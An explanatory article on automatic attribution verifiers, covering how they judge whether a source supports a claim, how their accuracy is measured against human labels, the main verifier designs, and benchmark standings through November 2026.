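# How accurately automatic attribution verifiers match human judgments

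## What an attribution verifier decides and how its accuracy is scored

An attribution verifier is a model that takes a claim and a source and decides whether the source supports the claim. Researchers measure its accuracy by comparing its verdicts with the labels that people gave to the same pairs. Language models that answer questions from search results or documents usually cite sources, but a citation helps the reader only if the cited page supports the sentence. Checking this by hand is slow. A biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 separate facts, according to *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024), and comparing each fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of a single human judgment at about a dollar.

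### Support by a source

Much of the field takes its standard from the "Attributable to Identified Sources" framework (Rashkin et al., *Computational Linguistics*, 2023). A statement meets the standard if an ordinary reader who understands it in context would agree that "According to this source, [statement]". *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) writes an automatic verifier as a function A(d, c) → {0, 1}, which should output 1 only if document d fully supports all the information in claim c.

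Support in this sense does not depend on whether the claim is true. If a web page gives the wrong year for a battle, a claim that repeats that year is supported. A claim that gives the right year is unsupported if the page gives no year. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, a public ranking of verifiers, calls this property "grounded factuality" and distinguishes it from whether a model gets facts right from memory. Support is also separate from relevance, since a sentence can be fully supported by its source and still not answer the user's question.

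Four kinds of pair come up in practice, and Yue and colleagues give real examples of three, all from a search engine's answers. One answer gives the Moon's average temperature as −298°F at night and 224°F by day. The cited page gives the same figures, so the claim is supported. (The page limits them to the equator and middle latitudes, which the answer omits, so a strict reader could object.) Another answer puts German unemployment in 2020 at 4.31%, but the cited page gives 3.81%, so it contradicts the claim. A third says California had the highest average gas price of any state in June 2022, at $6.34 a gallon. The passage from the cited article mentions prices above $5 in ten states and a national average of $4.865, but no figure for California. The claim may well be right, but the passage doesn't confirm it.

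*MiniCheck* gives a good example of partial support, a one-sentence summary of a broadcast interview. According to the summary, some airlines say they cannot control things such as the weather and labor problems, and experts disagree. That sentence contains four smaller claims, because it gives the airlines' view and the experts' view on both weather and labor. In the transcript, the expert accepts the weather as an excuse and rejects only labor problems, so the claim that experts disagree about the weather fails and the other three hold.

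### Two labels

Research groups have divided these cases differently. Yue and colleagues use three labels and separate contradiction from missing information. *WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) also uses three, but grades the amount of support as supported, partially supported or not supported. These differences make results hard to compare, and most benchmarks now reduce the labels to two. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) did this for seven earlier datasets, and *MiniCheck* drops the separate label for contradiction because contradictions are rare in its test data.

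Under the two-way label, a claim is supported only if the source backs all of it, so partially supported claims count as unsupported. Kamoi and colleagues took sentences from Wikipedia, split each into smaller claims (three on average) and had workers compare every claim with the cited web pages. In their development set, 33.0% of the full sentences had complete support, 54.7% had partial support and 12.3% had none. The two-way version of their test therefore marks 67% of the sentences as unsupported, although the sources back some part of about four in five of those. The sample is deliberately difficult, because the researchers filtered out sentences that a small model could easily confirm. The label is still coarse enough that overlooking one wrong detail in an otherwise accurate sentence counts as the same error as accepting a complete invention.

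### Accuracy from one table of counts

All the common measures come from a table that crosses the human labels with the verifier's verdicts, known as a confusion matrix. Suppose that people have labeled 1,000 claims, 800 as supported and 200 as unsupported, and that a verifier gives these verdicts:

| Human label | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 720 | 80 | 800 |
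| Unsupported | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

The wrong acceptance rate is the share of unsupported claims that the verifier accepts, here 60 of 200, or 30%. The wrong rejection rate is the share of supported claims that it rejects, here 80 of 800, or 10%. These are the false-positive and false-negative rates, respectively, when "supported" is the positive label. A paper on detecting hallucinations may treat "unsupported" as the positive label instead, which swaps the two names.

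Error rates also depend on the denominator. Li and colleagues report false positives and false negatives as percentages of all examples. Half the claims in their test sets are unsupported, so a false-positive figure of 32.8% in their results means that the verifier accepted 65.6% of the unsupported claims.

Plain accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the human label. Here it is 720 plus 140 out of 1,000, or 86%. A verifier that accepted every claim without checking any would still score 80%, because it would get all 800 supported claims right and all 200 unsupported ones wrong. This problem grows as one label becomes rarer. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, construct a case in which 1% of the examples are positive and a rule that never gives the positive label reaches 99% accuracy.

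Balanced accuracy removes this advantage. It is the mean of the share of supported claims kept (90% in the example) and the share of unsupported claims caught (70%), which comes to 80%. The verifier that accepts everything scores 50%, the mean of 100% and 0%, which is the same as coin tossing. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, interprets balanced accuracy as the probability that the verdict is right on a claim chosen by picking one of the two labels at random and then a random claim with that label.

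Discrimination, or Youden's index J, is the share of supported claims the verifier accepts minus the share of unsupported claims it accepts. Here it is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Balanced accuracy is always (1 + J)/2, so the two measure the same thing on different scales.

Macro-F1 is based on the precision and recall of each label. Precision is the share of the verifier's uses of the label that are correct, and recall is the share of claims with that human label that the verifier also gives that label. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low. For the unsupported label, precision is 140/220, or 63.6%, recall is 70%, and F1 is 66.7%. For the supported label, F1 is 91.1%. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 78.9%. An F1 score is ambiguous without the name of its label or averaging rule, since 91.1%, 78.9% and 66.7% are all F1 scores for the same verifier.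 Opitz notes that some papers average precision and recall over the labels first, then combine the averages, and also call the result macro-F1. The two versions are nearly equal in this example, but on other data they can differ by as much as 50 points.

| Measure | Example verifier | Verifier that accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong acceptance rate | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong rejection rate | 10% | 0% |
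| Plain accuracy | 86% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 50% |
| Macro-F1 | 78.9% | 44.4% |
| Discrimination (J) | 0.60 | 0 |

Balanced accuracy, however, doesn't show whether a verifier's errors are mostly wrong rejections or wrong acceptances. A verifier with a 30% wrong rejection rate and a 10% wrong acceptance rate would also score 80%, but it would suit a very different use. Godbole and Jia found that leading verifiers with comparable scores had quite different mixtures of errors, and they recommend that developers publish both rates.

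They also track the gap between the overall rate of unsupported claims that people find and the rate that the verifier reports, which none of the measures above captures. In the example, people marked 20% of the claims as unsupported and the verifier marked 22%. The two rates are close even though 140 verdicts are wrong, because the errors in the two directions almost cancel.

### Thresholds and ranking

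Many verifiers produce a score, often between 0 and 1, and a claim counts as supported if its score is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold reduces wrong acceptances but increases wrong rejections. *MiniCheck* sets the threshold at the midpoint of the score range, usually 0.5, so that the test resembles use on new material without labeled examples. Tuning the threshold separately for each dataset usually gives somewhat higher results but requires labeled examples from that dataset.

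The effect of the threshold depends on how the scores are distributed. In a constructed example by Baygin and colleagues, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.28 raises the share of positive cases found from 82% to 95%, but reduces the share of negative cases correctly rejected from 94% to 81%. Most verifiers in the *MiniCheck* tests returned scores near the top or bottom of the range, so small shifts in the threshold changed little. A language model that answers only yes or no has no score to apply a threshold to, but changing its instructions can have a similar effect. When Li and colleagues reworded their prompts for GPT-3.5, overall performance barely improved, but the balance between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections shifted.

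The area under the ROC curve (AUC) evaluates a verifier's scores without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of supported claims accepted against the share of unsupported claims accepted at every threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, with ties counting half. For example, if two supported claims score 0.9 and 0.6 and two unsupported claims score 0.7 and 0.2, the supported claim scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

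AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high AUC does not guarantee good verdicts at a particular threshold. It also doesn't show whether the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the claims with a score of 0.8 turn out to be supported. Baygin and colleagues rescaled one set of predictions in three ways and got an AUC of 0.825 each time, although only one version was well calibrated.

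### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who label nearly everything as supported will agree most of the time even if neither reads the source. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two labelers chose independently but used each label as often as they actually do. Kappa can compare two people or a verifier with people. When more than two people label the same claims, researchers use related measures such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha.

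In the example, people call 80% of the claims supported and the verifier accepts 78%. By chance alone, they would agree on "supported" for 62.4% of the claims (0.80 × 0.78) and on "unsupported" for 4.4% (0.20 × 0.22), so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 66.8%. Observed agreement is 86%, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.668)/(1 − 0.668) = 0.192/0.332, or 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the score of the verifier that accepts everything.

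Kappa falls sharply when nearly all claims are supported, even if the verifier's error rates stay the same. In the next table, the verifier always wrongly accepts 30% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 10% of supported ones, and only the share of claims that are supported changes.

| Supported claims per 1,000 | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 | Kappa | Share of rejected claims that are unsupported |
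|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80.0% | 80% | 79.8% | 0.60 | 87.5% |
| 800 | 86.0% | 80% | 78.9% | 0.58 | 63.6% |
| 980 | 89.6% | 80% | 57.8% | 0.18 | 12.5% |

With 980 supported claims, chance agreement is about 87%, and the verifier gains only a little over two of the remaining 13 points. Baygin and colleagues give two tables that both have 85% agreement, but kappa is 0.70 when the labels are evenly mixed and 0.32 when one label dominates. They warn against taking the lower kappa as a sign of worse raters. Kappa is therefore hard to compare across datasets with different mixes of claims, as are plain accuracy and macro-F1. The last column of the table shows that in the 980 case, seven of every eight rejections are of claims that the source supports, which matters to anyone who acts on the verdicts.

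### Verdicts as rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces many answers. A program assigns each answer a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers with higher rewards more likely. A verifier can supply the reward. In a simple version, the policy writes an answer with citations, the verifier checks every claim against its source, and the reward is the share of claims it accepts, so an answer with eight of ten claims accepted gets 0.8. The reward is therefore too high when the verifier wrongly accepts an unsupported claim and too low when it wrongly rejects a supported one.

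## How the main types of verifier work

Verifiers differ in their training data, the form of their answer and how much of a long source they process at once. An invented example shows where each design is weak. An AI-written answer contains the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932 and cost $4 million to build" and cites a long web page about the bridge. An early paragraph on the page gives 1932 as the opening year. The page never gives the construction cost, but a much later paragraph gives $4 million as the cost of repairs in 1978. The page therefore supports only part of the sentence, so the correct verdict is "unsupported" when the only options are "supported" and "unsupported".

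### Entailment models

A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. It gives a probability to each of three possibilities: the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Researchers use the model as a verifier by entering the source as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, then treating the entailment probability as the support score. Contradiction and neutral both count as unsupported.

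Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues released a widely used NLI verifier with *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of methods for checking generated text against its source. They trained the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google language model, on about 1.7 million pairs of texts from datasets of entailment, fact verification and paraphrase. The input is a single string in which the words "premise" and "hypothesis" mark the two texts. The model outputs "1" for entailment and "0" otherwise, and the probability of "1" is the score.

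Most premises in such datasets are no longer than a few sentences, whereas a cited page can run to thousands of words. The usual remedy is to split the source D into chunks D₁, D₂ and so on, score the claim c against each chunk, and keep the highest score:

score(D, c) = maxᵢ P(Dᵢ entails c)

The reasoning is that one supporting passage is enough, and passages about other matters should not count against the claim.

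For the bridge, every chunk should get a low score, since none gives the construction cost. But the model returns one score for the whole claim and may not check the two facts separately. Suppose the opening chunk scores 0.6 because it matches half the claim, and the chunk on repairs scores 0.3. The maximum is 0.6, so the claim passes a threshold of 0.5. Longer sources give the verifier more chances to make this mistake. If each of ten chunks had an independent 5% chance of wrongly scoring above the threshold, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

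Chunking can also cause the opposite error. If a distant paragraph did give the construction cost, the page would support the whole claim, but no single chunk would contain both facts. A model that judged every chunk correctly would then reject a supported claim.

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues split the text into smaller pieces in *SummaC* (2022), a method for checking summaries. They scored every source sentence against every summary sentence. One version averages the highest score for each summary sentence, and another learns how to combine the whole distribution of scores. Because the method scores each source sentence separately, no single premise entails a statement that depends on two source sentences.

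### AlignScore

Zha, Yang and colleagues kept the two-text format in *AlignScore* (2023) but trained their model on a broader relation than entailment, which they called alignment. One text aligns with another if the second contains all the information in the first and does not contradict it. The researchers gathered 4.7 million examples from existing datasets for seven tasks: NLI, fact verification, paraphrase, semantic similarity, question answering, information retrieval and summarization. For question answering, they rewrote each question and answer as a statement and paired it with the passage. The pair counted as aligned only if the answer was correct.

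AlignScore's training tasks use different kinds of label, so the model has three output layers on top of one shared text encoder. One layer predicts one of three labels (aligned, contradictory or neutral), another predicts one of two, and the last predicts a graded similarity score. Training minimizes the sum of the three losses, so every dataset helps train the encoder. As a verifier, AlignScore uses only the probability of "aligned" from the three-label layer.

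For a long source, AlignScore makes chunks of roughly 350 tokens (words or pieces of words) that end at sentence boundaries. It also splits the text under test into its n sentences, c₁ to cₙ. If a(Dᵢ, cⱼ) is the alignment probability for one chunk and one sentence, the final score is

AlignScore(D, c) = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ a(Dᵢ, cⱼ)

Each sentence thus gets the score of its best chunk, and the text gets the average over its sentences.

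The bridge claim is one sentence, so averaging has no effect and the problems of taking a maximum remain. Suppose the answer instead uses two sentences, "The bridge opened in 1932. It cost $4 million to build," and they score 0.98 and 0.10. Both scores are right, but the average is 0.54 and the text passes. In a ten-sentence summary with nine sentences at 0.95 and an invented one at 0.05, the average is 0.86. Averaging makes sense for grading the overall quality of a summary, but text should be labeled "supported" only if every part is supported. Scoring the sentences separately and requiring each to pass avoids the problem.

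### MiniCheck

Tang and colleagues designed *MiniCheck* to address two weaknesses they saw in earlier verifiers, which often failed to check every fact in a claim and did poorly when support depended on several source sentences together. Real errors with human labels were too scarce and expensive to train on, so the researchers had GPT-4 generate about 7,000 examples by each of two procedures.

The first procedure, claim to document, starts with a claim that a person wrote and builds sources around it. It would work as follows for the bridge claim.

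1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into small facts: the bridge opened in 1932, and it cost $4 million to build.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the cost, these might be "The steelwork cost $3 million" and "Everything else in the construction budget came to $1 million".
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all the sentences in its own words, under instructions not to state the conclusions that follow from them. This document supports the claim.
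4. GPT-4 writes another document from the same list with one sentence missing, for example the one about the $1 million. The new document still discusses the bridge and its steelwork, but a reader can no longer work out the total.
5. GPT-4 combines the facts into smaller claims, and the procedure pairs these with the documents.

The missing sentence in step 4 makes the unsupported cases hard. The document still has the right topic and much of the right vocabulary, so a model can't reject the claim just because the texts look different. Because the fact might still follow from what was left, the researchers had GPT-4 check it against the remaining sentence of the pair and the claim's other facts. They kept the document only if the fact did not follow from them.

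Step 5 produces training examples that are similar but have different labels. A claim with l facts gives 2ˡ − 1 possible combinations of those facts, so the bridge claim, which has two, gives three. The document without the $1 million sentence still supports "The bridge opened in 1932", but it doesn't support the cost alone or the full claim. The same claim is also paired with two nearly identical documents, only one of which supports it. A model therefore has to compare the claim with the source to get the training labels right.

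The second procedure, document to claim, starts from real documents, because text generated by GPT-4 may differ from the text that verifiers check in practice. The researchers split each document into three chunks, and GPT-4 summarized each chunk in a sentence. They assumed that these summaries were accurate because the chunks were short. They then removed the sentences of a chunk one at a time and tested automatically which facts in the summary the remaining sentences still supported. A combination of facts counted as supported only if every fact in it was still supported. The researchers also compared each summary with the document's other two chunks, which might repeat some of the summary's facts in different words or leave them out.

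About 42% of the claim-to-document examples and 65% of the document-to-claim examples are unsupported. The documents are short, averaging 189 and 164 words respectively. The elaborate construction appears to matter, because models trained on simpler data did not learn to check several facts across several sentences. To make the simpler data, the researchers simply asked GPT-4 for supporting and non-supporting documents, or for summaries with errors inserted. One of the models trained this way did worse than chance on held-out claim-to-document examples.

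The labels also contain errors. Three of the researchers labeled 40 examples from each procedure without seeing the automatic labels, then settled their disagreements. The automatic labels matched the settled ones in 80% of the claim-to-document cases and 78% of the document-to-claim cases. The researchers' own initial labels matched the settled ones in 85% and 88% of cases on average, which means many cases were debatable. In one, the claim was that a couple married in the Scottish town of Spean Bridge, but the document placed them there only after they married.

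The group trained three models on synthetic examples. Two also learned from 21,000 examples from Adversarial NLI, a dataset that people wrote to defeat earlier NLI models. The third, MiniCheck-RBTA, is AlignScore trained further on the synthetic examples alone.

| Verifier | Starting model | Parameters | Task-specific training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 model from *TRUE* | T5-XXL | 11 billion | 1,697,000 |
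| AlignScore | RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 4,700,000 |
| MiniCheck-RBTA | AlignScore | 355 million | 14,000 |
| MiniCheck-DBTA | DeBERTa-v3-large | 355 million | 35,000 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | Flan-T5-large | 770 million | 35,000 |

A MiniCheck model takes a document and a claim and returns a support probability and a label. In an example that Tang, Laban and Durrett published with their code, the document describes students who gather in a library to study for final exams. The model gives 0.98 to the claim that they are preparing for an examination and 0.007 to the claim that they are on vacation. If a claim has several documents, it again gets the highest of their scores, so one supporting document is enough. The code treats the chunks of a long document the same way, so MiniCheck has the same weakness when the facts that support a claim lie far apart.

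The bridge claim resembles MiniCheck's training cases because the source supports one fact and lacks the other, so a model trained on those cases should reject it. The repair bill claim is less like them, because it attaches a correct figure to the wrong event, whereas removing a sentence to make a training case leaves information missing. MiniCheck also returns a single probability for the whole claim, so a user who sees a rejection can't tell which fact is unsupported.

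Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a later model from the company Bespoke Labs, uses the same approach but is about nine times the size of MiniCheck-FT5. Its synthetic data came from Llama-3.1-405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, rather than GPT-4. According to LLM-AggreFact, the company selected and prepared the data with a proprietary process, so outsiders can't examine that step as they can in the original work.

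### Language models as judges

An LLM judge needs no training on labeled pairs of claims and sources. A user gives a general language model the source, the claim and an instruction, and the model writes a verdict. In a zero-shot prompt, which contains no worked examples, only the instruction defines the task. Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), whose prompt the *MiniCheck* tests adapted, told the model that the article must support all the information in a summary and asked for a yes or no. Without such a rule, the model has no instruction for how to treat a half-right claim like the bridge claim.

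A few-shot prompt adds worked examples. One might pair a source with a claim that it only partly supports and give the answer "no", to show that partial support is not enough. But examples take up input space, and a judge may rely on their accidental features. For example, if every unsupported claim in the examples contains a wrong number, the judge may miss other kinds of error.

The order of reasoning and verdict matters because a language model writes one token at a time, each based only on the text before it. An explanation written after the verdict therefore cannot change it. A model that reasons first can list the two facts about the bridge, look for each in the page, note that the $4 million refers to repairs, and base its verdict on those notes. Reasoning first can still produce a wrong verdict. The judge may accept the claim because it correctly recalls from its training that the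 bridge cost $4 million, even though support depends only on the source. It may also decide that the repair bill is close enough. An overly strict judge may reject a fair paraphrase over a trivial difference.

Current models can read most web pages whole, so the judge doesn't need them split into chunks and can combine facts from distant paragraphs. But it then reads the opening date and the repair bill together, and nothing forces it to examine each relevant passage.

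The output is text that a program has to convert into a label, and this step sometimes fails. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) gave 2,992 claims to a general-purpose frontier model and counted the 13 that got no readable answer as unsupported. Large models are also expensive to run. In the 2024 *MiniCheck* tests, about 13,000 checks cost $107 with GPT-4 and $0.24 with MiniCheck-FT5.

### Decision models

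In September 2026, TypeSafe AI opened early access to Jev, a model that answers closed questions with probabilities and writes no text. Other companies soon released similar products, which Hobbs and Hinson call decision models. These are general tools for tasks such as sorting messages or ranking search results, but they can also be used to check a claim against a source, because that too is a closed question.

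A request consists of a "state" and one or more questions. For attribution, the state is the source and the question contains the claim. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three types of question, in which the model has to choose from a list, give a score on a scale, or judge whether a statement is true. The last type, which the company calls "Noul", returns a number between 0 and 1, and a user can apply a threshold to it, as with an NLI model. The software developer Willison (2026) explains in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* that "Noul" is short for Bernoulli, after the probability distribution for yes-or-no outcomes.

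An LLM judge needs one pass through the network for every token it writes. A decision model returns the probabilities for all the options in a single pass, according to *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026). This makes the decision model fast and cheap. Willison puts Jev's launch price at $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. At that rate, checking one claim against a 5,000-token page costs about a fiftieth of a cent.

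The makers disclose little about training. TypeSafe AI calls its method "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions" and describes Jev as "neither small nor an LLM", but *Typed Decision Models* (2026) notes that the model's architecture, training data and reward are not public. Several rivals adapted open language models. Bespoke Labs built version 3 of its Nimble model as a small set of weights added to Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. The model card, Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke-Nimble-9B-v3*, names no training data. The newer nimble-v4 comes in sizes of 9 and 27 billion parameters. Cloudflare's *Introducing Clef* (2026) presents two open-source models, Clef and Clef-flash, and a service that lets developers fine-tune decision models on their own data by reinforcement learning. Tags on the model's page, Cloudflare's *clef*, identify Clef as a further-trained Qwen3.8. Hobbs and Hinson put both Clef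 and Perplexity's Decider v1.2 at 27 billion parameters.

The models also differ in how much text they accept. Clef accepts up to 64,000 tokens (Slashdot, *Cloudflare Tries to Outplay Jev With Open-Weight Clef Models*, 2026), which is enough for most web pages. *Beveridge* (2026) describes an open-weight family with a limit of 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words. In one version, that limit covers both the questions and the source. A longer source has to be split into chunks, which brings back the difficulties of combining chunk scores.

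On the bridge claim, a decision model has no written steps for separating the two facts. A score of 0.6 could mean that it found one fact and missed the other, or that it was unsure about the whole sentence. If the user enters only the claim as the statement to judge, the model may also rely on general knowledge to decide whether the claim is true. Asking whether the document supports every part of the claim comes closer to the standard for attribution.

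A probability is useful for setting thresholds only if it is calibrated and reasonably stable. *Typed Decision Models* reports that Jev changed 4 of 510 labels when researchers repeated identical requests. Jev's probabilities come in steps of 0.01, so a user can't rank claims more finely than that. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* found that one typing error could overturn even a decision made with a probability of 0.9999.

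### Checking each fact separately

All these designs can miss the missing construction cost because they judge the bridge sentence as a unit. A user of any verifier can split the claim into facts, check each one and accept the claim only if all of them pass. If the opening year scores 0.98 and the construction cost 0.10, the claim fails, and the user can see which fact failed. TypeSafe AI similarly advises Jev users to ask about each independent factor separately and combine the answers in code.

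Splitting has drawbacks. A careless split might turn "cost $4 million to build" into "The bridge cost $4 million", which the repair bill could seem to confirm. Pieces such as "It cost $4 million to build" are also unclear without the previous sentence. When Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite claims to make sense on their own, it changed between 11% and 57% of them, depending on the dataset. Their claims typically contained two to four facts, so checking each fact separately cost about two to four times as much. Small error rates also add up. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of supported facts and the errors are independent, it will reject 18.5% of fully supported four-fact claims.

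GauntletScore, built by Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells it, uses several models to check the parts of a claim. Two commercial decision models read every claim. The odds that the claim is supported start at even, and each answer shifts them by a capped amount. Evidence of a contradiction counts only if two models agree on it. A slower general-purpose model also checks the claim unless the first two both rate it as supported with high confidence. In Hobbs and Hinson's benchmark run, the system used this third model for about four in five claims.

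## Average scores on benchmarks labelled by people

A single dataset tests a verifier on one kind of text, such as news summaries or search engine answers, and a verifier that scores well on it may do worse on other kinds. Several research groups have therefore pooled existing human-labelled datasets and averaged the results. Three such collections are TRUE (2022), which predates the use of chatbots as judges, and AttributionBench and LLM-AggreFact, both from 2024.

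### TRUE

Earlier papers usually averaged a verifier's scores for each text-generating system and checked how well those averages correlated with human ratings. This shows whether the verifier can rank systems, but not how often it judges individual texts correctly. Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues instead evaluated verifiers on individual examples, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC).

The benchmark combines 11 datasets with about 105,000 examples. Five consist of news summaries, three of conversational replies that should be based on a given text, two of claims for fact verification and one of paraphrases. Models wrote most of the summaries and many of the replies, while people wrote the claims. The paraphrases came from swapping words or from translating sentences into another language and back. The labelers ranged from crowd workers to the researchers who built one of the datasets.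 A summary in SummEval counted as supported only if three experts all gave it five out of five, while several other datasets used a majority vote of three people.

Two NLI verifiers had the highest average AUCs of the 12 methods compared. An 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained on Adversarial NLI averaged 81.5 (guessing gives 50), and the simpler version of SummaC averaged 81.4. Q² was close behind at 80.7. It picks out phrases in the text under test and generates questions that those phrases answer. A second model answers the same questions from the source, and an NLI model compares the two sets of answers. For the bridge claim, Q² might generate the question "How much did the bridge cost to build?" The source gives no construction cost, so the answers should not match.

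The next best method scored 72.2, and counting shared words scored 63.8. These averages exclude the two fact verification datasets because SummaC was trained on examples from them. Averaging the three leading methods' scores for each example raised the AUC to 86.0, so they often failed on different examples.

Word counting did well on one dataset, a set of replies called BEGIN, where it scored 86.4 and the T5 model scored 82.6. It did well because supported replies in BEGIN share far more words with their sources than unsupported ones do. A high score on such a dataset is weak evidence that a verifier can follow meaning.

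### AttributionBench

For AttributionBench, Li and colleagues took most of their claims from AI-written answers and paired them with the evidence that accompanied each answer. Four of the seven datasets supply both training and test claims:

- ExpertQA has questions from specialists in many fields.
- Stanford-GenSearch has answers from four AI search engines, including Bing Chat.
- AttributedQA has questions from the NaturalQuestions dataset.
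- LFQA has long answers to questions from a forum where people ask for simple explanations.

These four provide 13,322 training claims and 1,610 test claims. The other three datasets (BEGIN, HAGRID and the search engine examples of Yue and colleagues) add 1,686 test claims but no training claims, so they test whether a trained verifier can handle unfamiliar material. People labeled the claims and, in most cases, also chose the passages that serve as evidence. The measure is macro-F1.

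| Verifier | Familiar datasets, before training | Familiar datasets, after training | New datasets, before training | New datasets, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.2 | 77.7 | 75.4 | 81.9 |
| GPT-4 | 67.2 | – | 78.0 | – |
| GPT-4 with written reasoning | 73.3 | – | 78.9 | – |
| T5 model from *TRUE* (11 billion parameters) | 72.2 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 83.4 |
| FLAN-UL2 (20 billion) | 73.6 | 78.5 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
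| AttrScore-FLAN-T5 (3 billion) | 68.1 | 77.7 | 74.6 | 84.2 |

Li and colleagues emphasize that even GPT-3.5, after training on their data, reached only about 80% (77.7 on the familiar datasets and 81.9 on the new ones). Model size made little difference after training. AttrScore-FLAN-T5, a small model that Yue and colleagues had trained on related tasks, matched GPT-3.5 on the familiar datasets and beat it on the new ones. Giving GPT-3.5 the user's question and the full answer as well as the claim did not help.

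The trained GPT-3.5 averaged 77.7, scoring between 82.0 and 83.9 on three of the familiar datasets but only 61.1 on ExpertQA. No trained model got above 61.8 on ExpertQA, although a third of the training claims came from it. If the models had only been unfamiliar with specialist questions, several thousand examples should have helped more. ExpertQA may contain claims whose labels can't be predicted from the evidence, a possibility that also matters for LLM-AggreFact, which includes ExpertQA.

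### LLM-AggreFact

Tang, Laban and Durrett built LLM-AggreFact to test the *MiniCheck* models. They wanted errors that occur naturally, so they left out two well-known datasets in which a model had inserted errors on instruction. They also excluded a set of biographies because its labelers might have used different articles from those a verifier would see. The original version had ten datasets and about 13,000 test claims. The maintainers later added RAGTruth, which brought the total to 29,320 claims.

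| Dataset | Test claims | Unsupported | Where the claims come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 558 | 10% | News summaries of several sentences |
| AggreFact-XSum | 558 | 49% | One-sentence news summaries |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | 726 | 24% | Summaries of broadcast interviews |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | 772 | 19% | Summaries of city council meetings |
| WiCE | 358 | 69% | Wikipedia sentences |
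| REVEAL | 1,710 | 77% | Steps in models' reasoning |
| ClaimVerify | 1,088 | 27% | Answers from AI search engines |
| FactCheck-GPT | 1,566 | 76% | Single facts from models' answers |
| ExpertQA | 3,702 | 20% | Answers to specialists' questions |
| LFQA | 1,911 | 41% | Long answers to everyday questions |
| RAGTruth | 16,371 | 8% | Output of models that had a source text |

Only WiCE consists of claims that people wrote. LLM-AggreFact describes all the labelers as experts, including both the linguists who labeled TofuEval and the workers who labeled WiCE.

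The public ranking averages each verifier's balanced accuracy across 11 datasets, giving each dataset equal weight. RAGTruth therefore counts as much as WiCE, although RAGTruth has more than half of the claims and WiCE has 358. The verifiers are not tuned to the individual datasets.

The first results, from 2024, covered the ten original datasets. AlignScore averaged 70.4 on them. The largest model in *MiniCheck*, MiniCheck-FT5, averaged 74.7, about level with Claude 3 Opus (74.1) and just behind GPT-4 (75.3). The T5 verifier from *TRUE* averaged 61.0, despite having 14 times as many parameters as MiniCheck-FT5. Training data mattered more than size, since MiniCheck-FT5 fell to 59.9 when trained without its synthetic examples.

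Splitting each claim into separate facts made little difference to average scores. It raised GPT-4's score from 75.3 to 75.6 and lowered MiniCheck-FT5's from 74.7 to 73.3. Later in 2024, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B ranked first, ahead of much larger general models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2.

### The standings in November 2026

By November 2026, decision models held the top five places. Hobbs and Hinson copied the published averages on 9 November, rechecked them on 15 November and compared them with results from their own system, GauntletScore.

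| System | Maker | Parameters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | Genstrata | Combination of models | 79.51 |
| nimble-v4-max | Bespoke Labs | 27 billion | 79.5 |
| Clef | Cloudflare | 27 billion | 79.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | Perplexity | 27 billion | 78.7 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | TypeSafe AI | Not given | 78.7 |
| d1-ultra | Liquid AI | Not given | 78.5 |
| nimble-v4 | Bespoke Labs | 9 billion | 77.8 |

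The order at the top means very little. GauntletScore leads nimble-v4-max, which averages 79.45, by only 0.06 points. AggreFact-CNN has 57 unsupported claims, and a verifier that catches one more of them gains 0.88 points on that dataset and 0.08 on the overall average, so one claim could reverse the order. Hobbs and Hinson put the 95% interval for their own average at 78.47 to 80.53, which also contains the averages of Clef, Decider and Jev. GauntletScore leads because of AggreFact-CNN, where it scores 76.45 and nimble-v4-max scores 67.6. On the other ten datasets, nimble-v4-max averages 80.6 and GauntletScore 79.8.

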